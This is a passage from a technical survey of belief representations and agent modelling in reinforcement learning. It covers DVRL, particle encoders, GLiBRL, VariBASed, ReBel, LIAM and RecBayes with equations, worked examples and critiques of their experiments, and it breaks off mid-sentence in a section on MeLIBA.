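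SimBelief also can't replace an exploration bonus. If two tasks differ only in the target's location and the agent has never reached either target, the predicted rewards, movements and actions are the same for both tasks, so the distance between them is zero. The similarity measure becomes informative only after the agent has achieved a first success through exploration. It can then help the agent apply that success to related tasks, which is how Zhang and Qian explain the fast adaptation.

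## Other ways to represent a belief: particles, exact posteriors and text

VariBAD's belief is a single Gaussian over a task that never changes, which suits many problems poorly. A robot might know that it is at one end of a long corridor but not which end. Its belief then has two peaks, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance peaks in the middle, where the robot isn't. The robot also moves, so a constant vector can't describe its position.

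### DVRL: a learned particle filter

A particle filter represents a belief as a collection of weighted guesses about the hidden state, called particles. In the version of the signal problem where the exits swap places with probability 0.1 before each new signal, the filter might start with 100 particles of equal weight, 80 for "left is good" and 20 for "right is good". It first simulates the possible swap for each particle. About a tenth of them switch, which leaves about 74 for left and 26 for right. Then a signal for left arrives. The filter weights each particle by the probability of that signal if the particle's guess is correct, which is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. Left now holds about 92% of the total weight. Finally, the filter resamples by drawing 100 new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights. This gives about 92 for left and 8 for right, close to the exact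 probability of 0.919 that Bayes' rule gives for left.

This filter works because it knows how often the exits swap and how accurate the signals are. Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, built an agent that learns such things from experience. Their method, DVRL, starts without even knowing what the hidden state consists of. Each particle $k$ has a memory vector $h^k$, a random latent variable $z^k$ and a weight $w^k$. After each action $a_{t-1}$ and observation $o_t$, the agent updates them in five steps:

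1. It resamples the particles in proportion to their previous weights.
2. For each particle, an encoder $q$ proposes a new $z_t^k$, based on the particle's memory, the action and the new observation.
3. A recurrent network computes the particle's new memory $h_t^k$.
4. The particle gets a new weight.
5. A second recurrent network reads all the particles one after another and summarises them in one vector, which the policy takes as input.

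The weight in the fourth step is

$$w_t^k = \frac{p(z_t^k \mid h_{t-1}^k, a_{t-1})\; p(o_t \mid h_{t-1}^k, z_t^k, a_{t-1})}{q(z_t^k \mid h_{t-1}^k, a_{t-1}, o_t)}$$

where $h_{t-1}^k$ is the memory the particle has after resampling. The numerator is large if the proposed value was plausible beforehand and explains the observation well. The denominator corrects for the fact that the encoder already had the observation when it made the proposal. In the example with the exits, a perfect encoder would propose left 92% of the time straight away, and every particle would get the same weight of 0.644. This is also the probability that the filter gave to the signal before it arrived. DVRL trains its networks to raise the logarithm of the average weight, summed over steps, which is a form of the ELBO for sequences. Resampling is what allows this sum. Without it, the weights would multiply over the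 whole episode, and the agent could not train on short stretches of experience.

DVRL adds this objective to an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and lets the gradient of return flow into the encoder and the model, whereas variBAD later blocked that gradient. Igl and colleagues designed DVRL this way because they wanted the hidden state to be useful for control as well as prediction, and they accepted that both losses would update the same networks.

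Igl et al. tested DVRL on Mountain Hike, a small navigation task, and on "flickering" Atari games, where the agent gets one frame at a time and half the frames are blank. DVRL beat recurrent policies trained only for return, including a baseline they had improved. In 2018 this was good evidence that a recurrent network needs help to form beliefs, but later results from well-tuned recurrent policies have weakened that evidence.

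DVRL also has to model each observation in full, which is hard for camera images full of irrelevant detail. *Discriminative Particle Filter Reinforcement Learning for Complex Partial Observations* (Ma, Karkus and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a filter that learns to update and weight the particles directly, without a model that could generate the observation. *ESCORT* (2025) argues that DVRL also struggles when beliefs have many dimensions with complex correlations between them. This is plausible, because a small set of particles covers a large space thinly.

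### How should a policy read the particles?

A policy network expects a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order, but particles form an unordered set. DVRL's second recurrent network reads them in sequence, so its summary may change if the same particles arrive in a different order. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) compared ways to handle this problem. They varied only the encoder, which turns particles into the policy's input, and kept the source of the belief, the policy network and the learning algorithm (PPO) the same.

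The simplest encoders compute statistics, either the mean and covariance or a longer list of moments. Four others use the cumulant-generating function (CGF). For particles $x_i$ with weights $w_i$ and a chosen probe vector $t$, this is

$$K(t) = \log \sum_i w_i\, e^{t \cdot x_i}$$

The gradient of $K$ is a weighted average of the particles, with more weight on those in the direction of $t$, so probes in different directions can pick out different clusters. The encoders use 64 probes, fixed or learned, and pass on either $K$ or its gradient.

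The other three encoders are neural networks for sets. Deep Sets passes each particle through the same small network and adds up the results, while PointNet takes the maximum instead. The Set Transformer uses attention to relate the particles to one another before combining them. For comparison, a tenth policy received a stack of recent observations instead of a belief.

The experiments used eight tasks. In Car–Flag, the agent must visit an information point to learn which end of a track gives the reward. In Ant Tag, a simulated ant hunts a moving target that it can detect only from nearby. The Lantern version shortens that distance, and the Hideout version has two possible layouts of hiding places with identical means and covariances. In Odd–Even, the agent guesses a whole number from noisy observations that are always odd if the number is odd and always even if it is even. The three beacon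 tasks involve five survivors, each marked by a cluster of particles. The agent must reach all five (Sweep), only the survivor whose cluster has the fewest particles (Faint) or only the one whose particles are most scattered (Diffuse).

The table gives success rates in percent, except for Beacon Sweep, where it gives the percentage of survivors reached. The last column is for a Set Transformer trained to predict a task-specific label, then frozen while the policy trained.

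| Task | Mean and covariance | CGF gradient, learned probes | Deep Sets | PointNet | Set Transformer | Set Transformer, pretrained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car–Flag | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | not run |
| Ant Tag | 55 | 75 | 85 | 69 | 87 | 87 |
| Lantern Ant Tag | 32 | 36 | 59 | 29 | 43 | 36 |
| Hideout Ant Tag | 29 | 73 | 75 | 75 | 73 | 71 |
| Odd–Even | 31 | 42 | 31 | 57 | 22 | 87 |
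| Beacon Sweep | 22 | 94 | 97 | 98 | 21 | 100 |
| Faint Beacon | 13 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 88 |
| Diffuse Beacon | 13 | 26 | 15 | 30 | 11 | 91 |

When the encoder learned only from reward, Deep Sets, PointNet and the CGF gradient were the most reliable. The mean and covariance did badly wherever the shape of the belief mattered. Even the better encoders achieved little on Faint and Diffuse Beacon, where choosing a survivor at random would succeed 20% of the time. The Hideout scores may also overstate how good the encoders are. The target is in the nearer of its two possible dens 74% of the time, so a policy that learned to search only that den would score about as well as the best ones.

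Pretraining helped when it taught the encoder something the policy needed. Gupta and colleagues first trained encoders so that a decoder could rebuild the particles from their output. This raised the Set Transformer's score from 21% to 87% of survivors on Beacon Sweep, where the policy needs to know where the clusters are, but left it at 13% on Faint Beacon, where the policy must compare them. Training on a task-specific label raised the Faint Beacon score to 88%. On Lantern Ant Tag, however, the label was the target's position, and pretraining on it cut Deep Sets from 59% to 30%. An encoder that learns to output one best guess can lose the uncertainty that the ant needs to search.

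So an encoding from which one can rebuild the belief is not always a good input for a policy, and neither is a belief trained on variBAD's ELBO. However, the largest gains came from privileged training information, and in the beacon tasks the label was the direction and distance to the correct survivor, which is most of the solution. The comparison also gives little evidence on whether beliefs work better than memory, because it had no recurrent policy and the stack of observations covered only 8 steps of Ant Tag episodes that could last 400.

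### Posterior collapse and the amortisation gap

*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) argues that variational training, which variBAD and PEARL use to learn their beliefs, often produces task representations that hardly differ between tasks. It attributes this to two known problems.

Posterior collapse happens when the encoder outputs the prior whatever the agent has observed, and the decoder learns to predict without the latent variable. Training may not prevent this. In the signal problem, a decoder that ignores the latent variable and gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each gets an ELBO of −0.693 for a single signal, exactly the same as a perfect encoder and decoder. The latent variable helps only when the decoder has to predict several signals together, and even with two signals the perfect model's ELBO is just 0.066 nats higher. An encoder can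 therefore learn nothing about the good exit and still get almost the same ELBO as a perfect one.

The amortisation gap is the ELBO lost by using a shared network's output instead of the best distribution available for a given history. It arises because a single network has to produce the belief for every possible history. Fitting a separate distribution to each history would be more accurate but much slower. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.70 after one signal for left, when the correct belief is 0.80. With an accurate decoder, the ELBO is then −0.721 instead of −0.693, so the gap is 0.028.

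### GLiBRL: an exact posterior for a linear model

GLiBRL, an alternative by You and Kurniawati, restricts its model so that it can compute the posterior exactly. A neural network turns each step of experience into a list of features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features plus Gaussian noise, and the next state follows a similar formula. All tasks share the network and differ only in the weights and noise level, so the agent has to infer only these. This is a linear regression problem with a long-known exact solution.

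Let $C$ be the matrix of features, with one row per step, and let $r$ be the list of rewards. The prior over the weights has mean $M$ and precision $\Xi$, where higher precision means less uncertainty. The posterior is then

$$\Xi' = C^\top C + \Xi, \qquad M' = \Xi'^{-1}\big(C^\top r + \Xi M\big)$$

The new mean combines the prior mean with the data, giving the data more weight as they accumulate. With one feature that always equals 1, a prior mean of 0 and a prior precision of 1, the mean is 0.5 after one reward of 1 and 0.75 after three such rewards. Similar formulas update the noise level.

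The products $C^\top C$ and $C^\top r$ are sums over steps, so the order of the data doesn't matter. This lets GLiBRL train its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience. The agent can also update the posterior one step at a time, and the computation for each update grows with the square of the number of features. The probability of the data also has a closed formula, so GLiBRL can train the feature network on it directly, without an ELBO.

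The posterior is exact only for this linear model. If a task does not fit the model, the agent's calculation is still exact, but it rests on slightly wrong assumptions. In the signal problem, for instance, the good exit is either left or right, but a bell curve over weights also spreads probability over values in between.

On simulated robots in MuJoCo, GLiBRL matched or beat variBAD, RL² and a transformer-based method by up to 1.5 times, using a tenth of their training steps. It beat PEARL by up to 1.8 times. GLiBRL used SAC here while the three methods with ten times as many steps used PPO, which probably explains much of the saving. The Meta-World results are a better test of the model because GLiBRL used PPO there. It had the highest overall success rate of the methods tested on both ML10 and the larger ML45, which has 45 training tasks. On the five ML10 test tasks, its average rank over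 training was 2.50, against 3.94 for variBAD, though the older MAML had a slightly better 2.25. On ML45, GLiBRL had the best average rank at 2.32, against 3.83 for variBAD.

These results show that GLiBRL works well, but not that collapse or amortisation gaps held variBAD back. In the GLiBRL paper, You and Kurniawati support that diagnosis mainly by citing work on variational autoencoders in general. Better prediction also did not always bring more success. On ML10, a simpler treatment of the noise succeeded more often than the full one despite larger prediction errors. You and Kurniawati suggest that the more successful policy reached states that were harder to predict.

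GLiBRL's policy also receives less of the belief than variBAD's does. It gets only the posterior means, because training became very unstable when You and Kurniawati added the covariances. They also rescale the means to nearly constant length, which removes the difference between 0.5 and 0.75 in the example above. The agent therefore computes its uncertainty exactly, but the policy doesn't receive most of this information. That may matter little when dense rewards identify the task quickly, but it would matter in the signal problem.

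### Giving the policy a measure of uncertainty

Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, tested the value of this information on a task much like the signal problem. RWKV is a recurrent architecture that can train in parallel, as transformers do, but has a fixed-size memory. In Xiao's proposal, the policy reads an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty from this memory. The experiment used a small stand-in for the full architecture.

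A hidden label is either −1 or +1, and each observation is the label plus noise. The agent can wait, for a reward of −0.05, or guess, for a reward of 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The amount of noise varies between episodes and is also hidden, so the agent has to judge how far to trust its observations.

The policy with explicit uncertainty earned 0.919 on average, against 0.924 for an ordinary recurrent summary and 0.909 for a policy with no memory. When Xiao tested the policies on noisier episodes than any in training, the scores were 0.650, 0.643 and 0.630, in the same order. With three seeds and standard deviations of about 0.01, these differences are too small to mean much. The task is also too easy to show whether explicit uncertainty helps, since memory added only 0.015 in the first test. Training the estimate and its uncertainty to match the true posterior, which the simulator can supply,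 lowered the score on the noisier episodes to 0.634.

### VariBASed: planning with a learned belief

All of these policies react to the current belief, so they must have learned during training that, for example, a belief of 0.80 calls for another signal. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a planner that can work this out by simulating future rewards and states. To do this, VariBASed keeps its learned model after training, which variBAD does not.

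The planner uses sequential Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes particle filters. Here each particle is a simulated future instead of a guess about the hidden state. The planner makes several copies of the current state and belief. In each copy, it samples an action from the policy, samples a reward and next state from the model, and passes the simulated experience through the encoder to get a new belief. It gives more weight to futures with high rewards and promising final states, resamples, and repeats the process for a few steps. The agent then trains its policy to imitate the actions the planner favoured.

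A planner must update the belief inside each imagined future. In the signal problem, an agent with a belief of 0.80 should buy another signal, because the result would raise the belief to 0.941 with probability 0.68 or lower it to 0.50 with probability 0.32. If the planner kept the belief at 0.80 throughout, buying the signal would look like a waste of 0.05. According to de Vries and colleagues, an earlier extension of variBAD with planning had this defect.

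To correct for the encoder's errors, the planner also draws possible tasks from the new belief and reweights them by comparing the encoder's output with what Bayes' rule would give if the previous belief were right. This should reduce the harm from an amortisation gap, but it does not correct errors in the previous belief.

The experiments were small and gave mixed results. On a gridworld with a hidden goal, performance improved considerably as the planner went from 8 particles and one step of lookahead to 32 particles and four steps. On a task of finding the best point of an unknown function, adding particles made the agent slightly worse when it looked one step ahead. De Vries and colleagues suspect that the noise from using few particles helped the agent explore. Their only baseline, RL², did not learn at all, which they say may be due to poor tuning. RL² came close to Bayes-optimal return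 on variBAD's gridworld, so its failure here probably has more to do with the set-up than with a lack of planning. It is still unknown whether a planner beats a well-trained policy that acts on the belief without planning.

### ReBel: beliefs written as text

A language model can write down its belief in words. In *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent called ReBel writes its belief at every step, then a short piece of reasoning, then an action. The next prompt contains the written belief and the agent's last two actions but no earlier observations, so the written belief serves as the agent's memory.

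For training, the belief amounts to a list of yes-or-no statements about the task, such as whether an object is in a certain box. This is much cruder than a probability distribution. In the signal problem, beliefs of 0.80 and 0.985 would both become "left is good". But the prompt also includes a list of unconfirmed facts, so the agent can roughly record doubt.

ReBel rewards the agent for beliefs that agree with later observations. Let $m_{t,k}$ be 1 if the next observation makes it possible to check statement $k$, and let $C_{t,k}$ be 1 if the observation supports what the agent wrote. The consistency reward is the share of checkable statements that were right:

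$$r_t^{\text{cons}} = \frac{\sum_k m_{t,k}\,C_{t,k}}{\sum_k m_{t,k}}$$

If nothing can be checked, the step gets no consistency reward. If the evidence arrives later, the reward goes to the step where the agent wrote the statement.

ReBel also uses the written beliefs to assign credit to actions. A common method, GRPO, runs the agent several times on the same task and reinforces the runs that did better than average, without distinguishing good steps from bad ones. GiGPO compares individual steps with the same observation, while ReBel compares steps with the same written belief. Two identical-looking rooms can call for different actions if the agent has already searched one of them, and grouping by belief separates these cases.

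Tang and colleagues tested ReBel with a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, ReBel succeeded 93.2% of the time, against 72.8% for GRPO and 86.7% for the better version of GiGPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it bought the right product 75.1% of the time, against 56.8% for GRPO and 67.4% for GiGPO. GiGPO had a higher average score on WebShop, 83.5 to 79.8, because that score also gives credit for partly correct purchases.

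Unlike the other methods, ReBel began with supervised training on a few hundred expert runs, mainly to teach it the format. This does not explain its lead, since a model with only that training solved 3.6% of ALFWorld tasks. Starting from the same model, Tang and colleagues then added ReBel's parts one at a time:

| Training method | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.9% |
| With written beliefs | 78.1% |
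| With steps grouped by belief | 93.0% |
| With the consistency reward | 96.9% |

Most of the benefit came from writing the belief down and using it to compare steps. Despite the paper's title, rewarding beliefs contributed the least. This last improvement amounts to five more successes on the 128 test tasks, or about four percentage points, which is about as much as ReBel's results varied between seeds.

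An agent can also earn the consistency reward by checking things it already knows, and it gets nothing extra for resolving an important doubt, so it still has to learn from task success which facts are worth finding out. Someone also has to choose the statements in advance, and there must be a way to check them against observations, which is fairly easy in a text game about household objects. Tang and colleagues expect that camera images or continuous control would need a different form of belief.

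## LIAM: modelling other agents from local observations

The best evidence about another agent's policy is a record of what that agent observes and does. A deployed agent often can't get this record, because the other agent may be out of view or unable to communicate, or because nobody knows what its sensors detect. Most earlier methods still needed it. Albrecht and Stone assumed throughout their survey that the modelling agent has some way to identify what others do, and they listed reconstructing policies under partial observability as an open problem. The neural agent models of He and colleagues (2016) and Grover and colleagues (2018) also took the other agent's observations or trajectory as input.

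Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021) introduced Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM) in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. LIAM trains a network to reproduce the other agent's observations and actions from the controlled agent's own history. The other agent's data is privileged information, used only in training. A designer who trains agents in a simulator usually runs all of them, and so can save everything they observe and do. After training, the controlled agent needs only its own history.

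### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

LIAM controls one agent. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks a policy for the other agents at random from a fixed set, and they follow it until the episode ends. The controlled agent is not given the policy's identity, even during training. Papoudakis and colleagues treat all the other agents as a single modelled agent with combined observations and actions. Because the modelled agent's policy is fixed during the episode, the game reduces to a POMDP for the controlled agent.

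Let $o_t$ and $a_t$ be the controlled agent's observation and action at step $t$, and $\tilde o_t$ and $\tilde a_t$ those of the modelled agent. The encoder $f$ is a recurrent network that turns the controlled agent's history into a vector $z_t = f(o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$. The decoder takes only $z_t$ and has two outputs, an estimate $g(z_t)$ of the modelled agent's current observation and a probability for each action it might be taking. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the two networks minimise

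$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\,\|g(z_t)-\tilde o_t\|^2 \;-\; \log p(\tilde a_t \mid z_t)\Big]$$

The first term is the squared error of the estimated observation. The second is large when the decoder gave a low probability to the action the modelled agent took.

The policy takes $o_t$ and $z_t$ as input and learns to maximise return with advantage actor-critic (A2C). It trains at the same time as the encoder and decoder, but the gradient of return does not reach the encoder. VariBAD also blocks this gradient, and both methods discard the decoder after training. But variBAD's decoder predicts the agent's own rewards and states over the whole trajectory, while LIAM's predicts other agents' observations and actions at the current step. LIAM's $z_t$ is also a plain vector, with no variance and no penalty for departing from a prior.

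A plain vector can still represent uncertainty. The expected squared error is lowest when the decoder outputs the probability-weighted average of the possible values. Suppose the signals in the signal problem come from a guide who knows the good exit, and the guide's observation is 1 if the left exit is good and 0 if the right one is. After one signal for left, the left exit is good with probability 0.80. An output of 0.80 then has an expected squared error of 0.16, against 0.20 for an output of 1 and 0.25 for an output of 0.5. Minimising the loss therefore requires the encoder to provide the information the decoder needs to output the correct belief.

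Training with privileged information can't let the agent infer more at execution time than its own history implies. If that history leaves the other agent equally likely to be a guide or a saboteur, the best output is still a probability of 0.5 for each, however many of the other agent's observations the designer recorded for training.

### Three games with ten policies each

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM on a cooperative game, a mixed one and a competitive one, with ten fixed policies for the modelled agent in each.

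In double speaker-listener, the cooperative game, two agents must each reach the landmark that matches their own colour, which is red, green or blue. Each agent sees the other's colour but not its own, and can send the other a message at every step. The reward is the negative of the agents' average distance from their landmarks. The partner's ten policies use different messages for the same colours, so the agent must work out its partner's code during the episode.

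Level-based foraging takes place on a 20-by-20 grid with two agents and four pieces of food. Each agent and piece of food has a level, and agents can pick up a piece of food only if they are next to it and their levels add up to at least its level. The controlled agent has to cooperate on the difficult pieces but can take easy ones for itself. It sees only four cells in each direction, while the modelled agent sees the whole grid. Four of the modelled agent's policies are hand-written rules, such as going to the closest food, and the other six were trained with reinforcement learning.

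In predator-prey, the controlled agent is the prey, and the three predators are together treated as the modelled agent. The prey receives a reward of +1 if a single predator catches it and −1 if two or more do. Each predator policy is a random combination of hand-written and trained behaviours.

The comparison included five baselines, all trained with A2C. They differ mainly in what they learn to predict and what information they use.

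| Method | Extra training target | Input when in use |
|---|---|---|
| LIAM | Modelled agent's observations and actions | Own observations and actions |
| Full-information model (FIAM) | Modelled agent's observations and actions | Modelled agent's trajectory as well |
| No agent model (NAM) | None; a recurrent policy trained only for return | Own observations and actions |
| variBAD | Own observations and rewards | Own observations and actions |
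| Classifier (CBAM) | Which of the ten policies the modelled agent is following | Own observations and actions |
| Contrastive model (CARL) | Which of several recorded trajectories of the modelled agent belongs to this episode | Own observations and actions |

In all three games, LIAM's average return over five seeds was closer to the full-information model's than to the recurrent policy's. In some cases it nearly matched the full-information model. The classifier came close to LIAM in double speaker-listener, where the policies differ clearly, but could not distinguish the policies in the other two games. When Papoudakis and colleagues then combined every way of speaking with every way of moving to make 100 partners for double speaker-listener, the classifier fell well behind LIAM in that game too.

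For every method, the other agents used the same policies in testing as in training. The results therefore show how well an agent can recognise and respond to familiar partners within one episode, not how well it copes with new ones.

### How an agent infers its own colour

In one episode of double speaker-listener, the controlled agent was red and its partner was blue. The partner's observation includes the controlled agent's colour as three numbers, with a 1 for the true colour and a 0 for the other two. The decoder's estimates of these numbers therefore indicate what $z_t$ contains about the controlled agent's colour.

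At the start, all three estimates were near 0.3, close to the one-third that minimises squared error when the colours are equally likely. At step 7 the estimate for blue was highest, and the agent began moving towards the blue landmark. Meanwhile it sent different messages and observed where its partner went. After the tenth exchange, the estimate for red was highest, and the agent turned towards the correct landmark.

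The partner's movements probably help because each of the ten policies combines one way of speaking with one way of responding. The agent can see its partner's colour, so if a blue partner heads for the blue landmark after a certain message, it evidently reads that message as "blue". This narrows down which policy the partner is following, and so what the partner's own messages mean. Across many episodes, the decoder identified the agent's colour more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

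The agent can only reason this way if it remembers the messages it sent. When Papoudakis and colleagues removed the agent's own actions, which include its messages, from the encoder's input, returns fell significantly. Returns also fell when they removed the agent's observations, or when they trained the decoder to reconstruct only the partner's observations or only the partner's actions.

It is less clear that the agent varied its messages in order to learn. The policy samples its actions from a learned distribution, which earned significantly more reward than always taking the most likely action, so some of the useful variety may have come from chance.

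### How much the comparison proves

The original versions of variBAD and RL² receive the reward at each step. Papoudakis and colleagues didn't give the reward to LIAM, and they also withheld it from variBAD's encoder and from the recurrent policy, which is otherwise much like RL², so that all the methods had consistent inputs. But in double speaker-listener, one reward is almost enough to solve the problem. Suppose the partner is 2 units from its correct landmark, the blue one, and the controlled agent is 1 unit from the red landmark, 2 from the green and 3 from the blue. A reward of −1.5 means that the two agents' distances from their correct landmarks add up to 3, so the controlled agent must be 1 unit from its own, which is the red one. A recurrent policy that received the reward could have learned to do this calculation instead of exchanging messages.

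Among the methods that reconstruct data and don't need the modelled agent's trajectory at execution time, only LIAM trained on that trajectory. Its advantage over variBAD and the recurrent policy could therefore come from explicit inference or from the extra information. An ablation that helps to separate these explanations kept LIAM's encoder but trained the decoder to reproduce the controlled agent's own next observation and action. It had the lowest return of all six ablations, so adding a prediction loss was not enough, and most of the benefit seems to come from the modelled agent's data. How the data is used also matters, since the contrastive model trained on the same trajectories and did worse than LIAM.

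*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, tested LIAM more strictly. It compared LIAM with a recurrent policy trained by PPO, using the same recurrent architecture and number of training steps for both and trying up to 140 settings for each method on each task. The teammates in the final test had not appeared in training. LIAM brought little or no benefit on two smaller versions of level-based foraging, but it did better than PPO in a cramped kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked, where partners must take on different roles.

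On Mini Hanabi, LIAM did much worse. This is surprising, because Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, so a partner's observation contains exactly what the agent needs to know, as in double speaker-listener. *JaxAHT* suggests that PPO's memory may already capture enough about the teammate, in which case LIAM's extra loss adds nothing and may conflict with maximising return. In the original LIAM the two losses train separate networks, so any harm would be less direct. For example, $z_t$ might be full of details that reduce the decoder's error but don't help the policy.

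More accurate predictions don't reliably bring more return. Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *TransAM*, replaced LIAM's recurrent encoder with a transformer and compared the two methods in four games. LIAM predicted the other agents' actions less accurately than most of the alternatives, yet its returns were close to those of an agent that received the others' observations and actions directly. Two methods that specialised in imitating the other agents' policies often predicted better than LIAM but got much lower returns. The same mismatch appeared between versions of TransAM. In a cooperative navigation game, averaging the transformer's outputs over time instead of using the latest one reduced accuracy from 86% to 62%, but return fell only from −48.8 to −49.4.

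### A vector or a distribution?

In the sixth ablation, Papoudakis and colleagues tested whether LIAM would improve if its encoder produced a Gaussian distribution, as variBAD's does. This variational version did worse than ordinary LIAM in double speaker-listener. Its encoder output a mean and a variance, and its loss included a Kullback–Leibler penalty for departing from a prior. They tried two priors, one learned from the encoder's memory and one equal to the previous step's posterior, as in variBAD, and both led to similar returns.

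They blame the penalty, which they think was too restrictive and made $z_t$ less informative. The episode with the red agent suggests how this could happen. When the previous posterior is the prior, every revision adds to the penalty, including a useful one such as changing from blue to red. However, reducing the penalty's weight or using a different distance measure brought no important benefit over ordinary LIAM.

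The result does not show that uncertainty is useless to the policy. The variational version gave the policy only the mean, so the ablation did not test whether a policy does better when it also receives the variance, as variBAD's does. Ordinary LIAM's vector could already encode uncertainty, as the three estimates near 0.3 show. The ablation suggests that an agent can represent uncertainty about a colour without a probability distribution over $z_t$. A designer who wants a belief can train a deterministic network to output probabilities, provided the training data contain the hidden fact.

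### What LIAM requires

LIAM requires the modelled agent's behaviour to affect what the controlled agent observes. Otherwise, the encoder has no evidence about that behaviour, and the decoder can only learn an average over the possible trajectories. LIAM's experiments used short lists of numbers as observations. Camera images would be harder, since most pixels contain no information about the other agent. The decoder's output also grows with the number of agents, because it must reproduce every agent's observation and action.

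Fixed policies are a bigger restriction. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) describes an extension in which all the agents learn and each has its own encoder and decoder, so each decoder has to predict behaviour that keeps changing during training. MeLIBA addresses a different problem, modelling an agent that adapts to the controlled agent during an episode. Papoudakis and colleagues leave opponents that deliberately mislead the model to future work.

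Privileged training information is easy to get when the designer supplies every agent in the simulator but, as Ma, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, much harder to get when the partner is a person. Their method, CLAM, learns only from the controlled agent's own observations. It takes two stretches from each recorded episode, masks some steps in one of them, and trains a transformer to give the two stretches similar vectors and stretches from different episodes dissimilar ones. The modelled agent keeps one policy throughout an episode, so both stretches reflect the same policy.

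They also share anything else that stays constant in the episode, such as the agents' levels in foraging, so the encoder might learn to recognise those instead. With ten equally likely policies, about a tenth of the pairs that CLAM pushes apart have the same policy. Even so, Ma and colleagues reported higher returns than LIAM's in foraging, predator-prey and two StarCraft scenarios, and in predator-prey the vectors clustered clearly by policy. Their baseline without an agent model was plain PPO, so the experiments don't show whether CLAM does better than a recurrent policy trained only for return.

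### RecBayes: labels instead of the partner's observations

*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) also works without recording what teammates observe or do. Its agent joins an existing team with no chance to coordinate beforehand and has to identify both the team and its task. The method assumes the agent has practised with every possible combination of team and task.

For each known combination $k$, RecBayes trains a separate policy $\pi^k$ and saves the agent's own observations and actions from that practice. It then trains a recurrent classifier to predict $k$ from such a history. In use, the agent mixes its policies according to the classifier's probabilities:

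$$\pi(a \mid h_t) = \sum_k p(k \mid h_t)\,\pi^k(a \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the agent's history up to step $t$. Training RecBayes requires neither the true state of the environment nor the teammates' actions, but each recording must be labelled with its team and task. LIAM does not use labels for its partner's policy, so RecBayes replaces one kind of privileged training information with another. Labels are easy to collect if the agent practises with known teams one at a time, but the number of policies grows quickly, with ten teams and ten tasks requiring a hundred.

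The experiments used foraging and predator-prey on grids of up to 10 by 10 cells, with almost a million states. The agent saw only the 5-by-5 area around it. Teams followed one of three strategies for choosing and approaching a target, and tasks differed in the side from which each member had to approach it. The table gives the average number of steps to finish an episode on the larger grids. "Told" means a PPO policy was given the correct team and task from the start. RecBayes also uses PPO policies here. The score is 1 for matching the original teammate and 0 for matching a random policy.

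| What the agent must identify | Original teammate | Told | RecBayes | Random policy | RecBayes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging: task | 9.3 | 33.7 | 66.5 | 411.8 | 0.86 |
| Foraging: team | 11.5 | 15.7 | 19.3 | 230.2 | 0.96 |
| Foraging: both | 10.3 | 26.7 | 37.4 | 339.0 | 0.92 |
| Predator-prey: task | 12.1 | 17.5 | 78.7 | 457.7 | 0.85 |
| Predator-prey: team | 42.2 | 31.8 | 32.7 | 271.1 | 1.04 |
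| Predator-prey: both | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 353.0 | 0.99 |

Ribeiro and colleagues call a score above 0.90 near-optimal, which RecBayes reached in 10 of 12 settings with PPO and 11 of 12 with a model-based algorithm. But the random policy is so slow that an agent can score well despite large delays. In foraging where both team and task were unknown, RecBayes scored 0.92 while taking more than three times as long as the original teammate. Part of that delay comes from the PPO policies, since even "Told", the agent given the correct team and task, took 26.7 steps. Comparing RecBayes with "Told" is a fairer way to measure the delay caused by not knowing the team or task. The difference was small when only the team was unknown, but when only the task was unknown, RecBayes took twice as long as "Told" in foraging and four and a half times as long in predator-prey.

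The classifier recognised tasks more quickly than teams, so identification time alone does not explain these delays. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that remaining doubt about the task does more harm than remaining doubt about the team. The mixing rule may add to this harm, because choosing actions from a weighted mixture of policies is the same as drawing a new hypothesis from the belief at every step and following its policy. An agent unsure whether to approach from the north or the south may therefore keep changing direction, like the corridor agent that redraws its hypothesis too often.

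The rule would fail on the signal problem for the same reason that posterior sampling does. Each policy trained for a known exit leaves at once, so a mixture of these policies never buys a signal, however accurate the classifier is. A single policy that receives the classifier's probabilities as input could learn to buy signals, because it would train on episodes in which the good exit was still unknown.

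Papoudakis and colleagues' classifier baseline is a policy of this kind, and it matched LIAM only where the partner's policies were easy to tell apart. Ribeiro and colleagues did not compare RecBayes with LIAM or with a single recurrent policy trained with all the teams. Their results show that an agent can recognise familiar teams from its own observations, but not that separate policies and a classifier are the best way to use that ability.

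## MeLIBA: beliefs about agents that adapt

Other agents often react to what the controlled agent does. For example, a driver may let a car in if it waits but block it if it tries to push in. The driver's next move depends on a lasting trait and on what has happened so far in the encounter, so a useful belief about the driver has to cover both.

### A belief over strategies

Interactive Bayesian reinforcement learning treats another agent's strategy as the hidden part of the problem. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier proposed an early, short-sighted method of this kind in 2003. Hoang and Low (2013), in *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents*, then derived the Bayes-optimal policy. Let $\lambda$ be the unknown parameters of the other agent's behaviour, and let $p(v \mid s,\lambda)$ be the probability that it plays action $v$ in state $s$. When the agent sees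 $v$, its belief $b(\lambda)$ becomes

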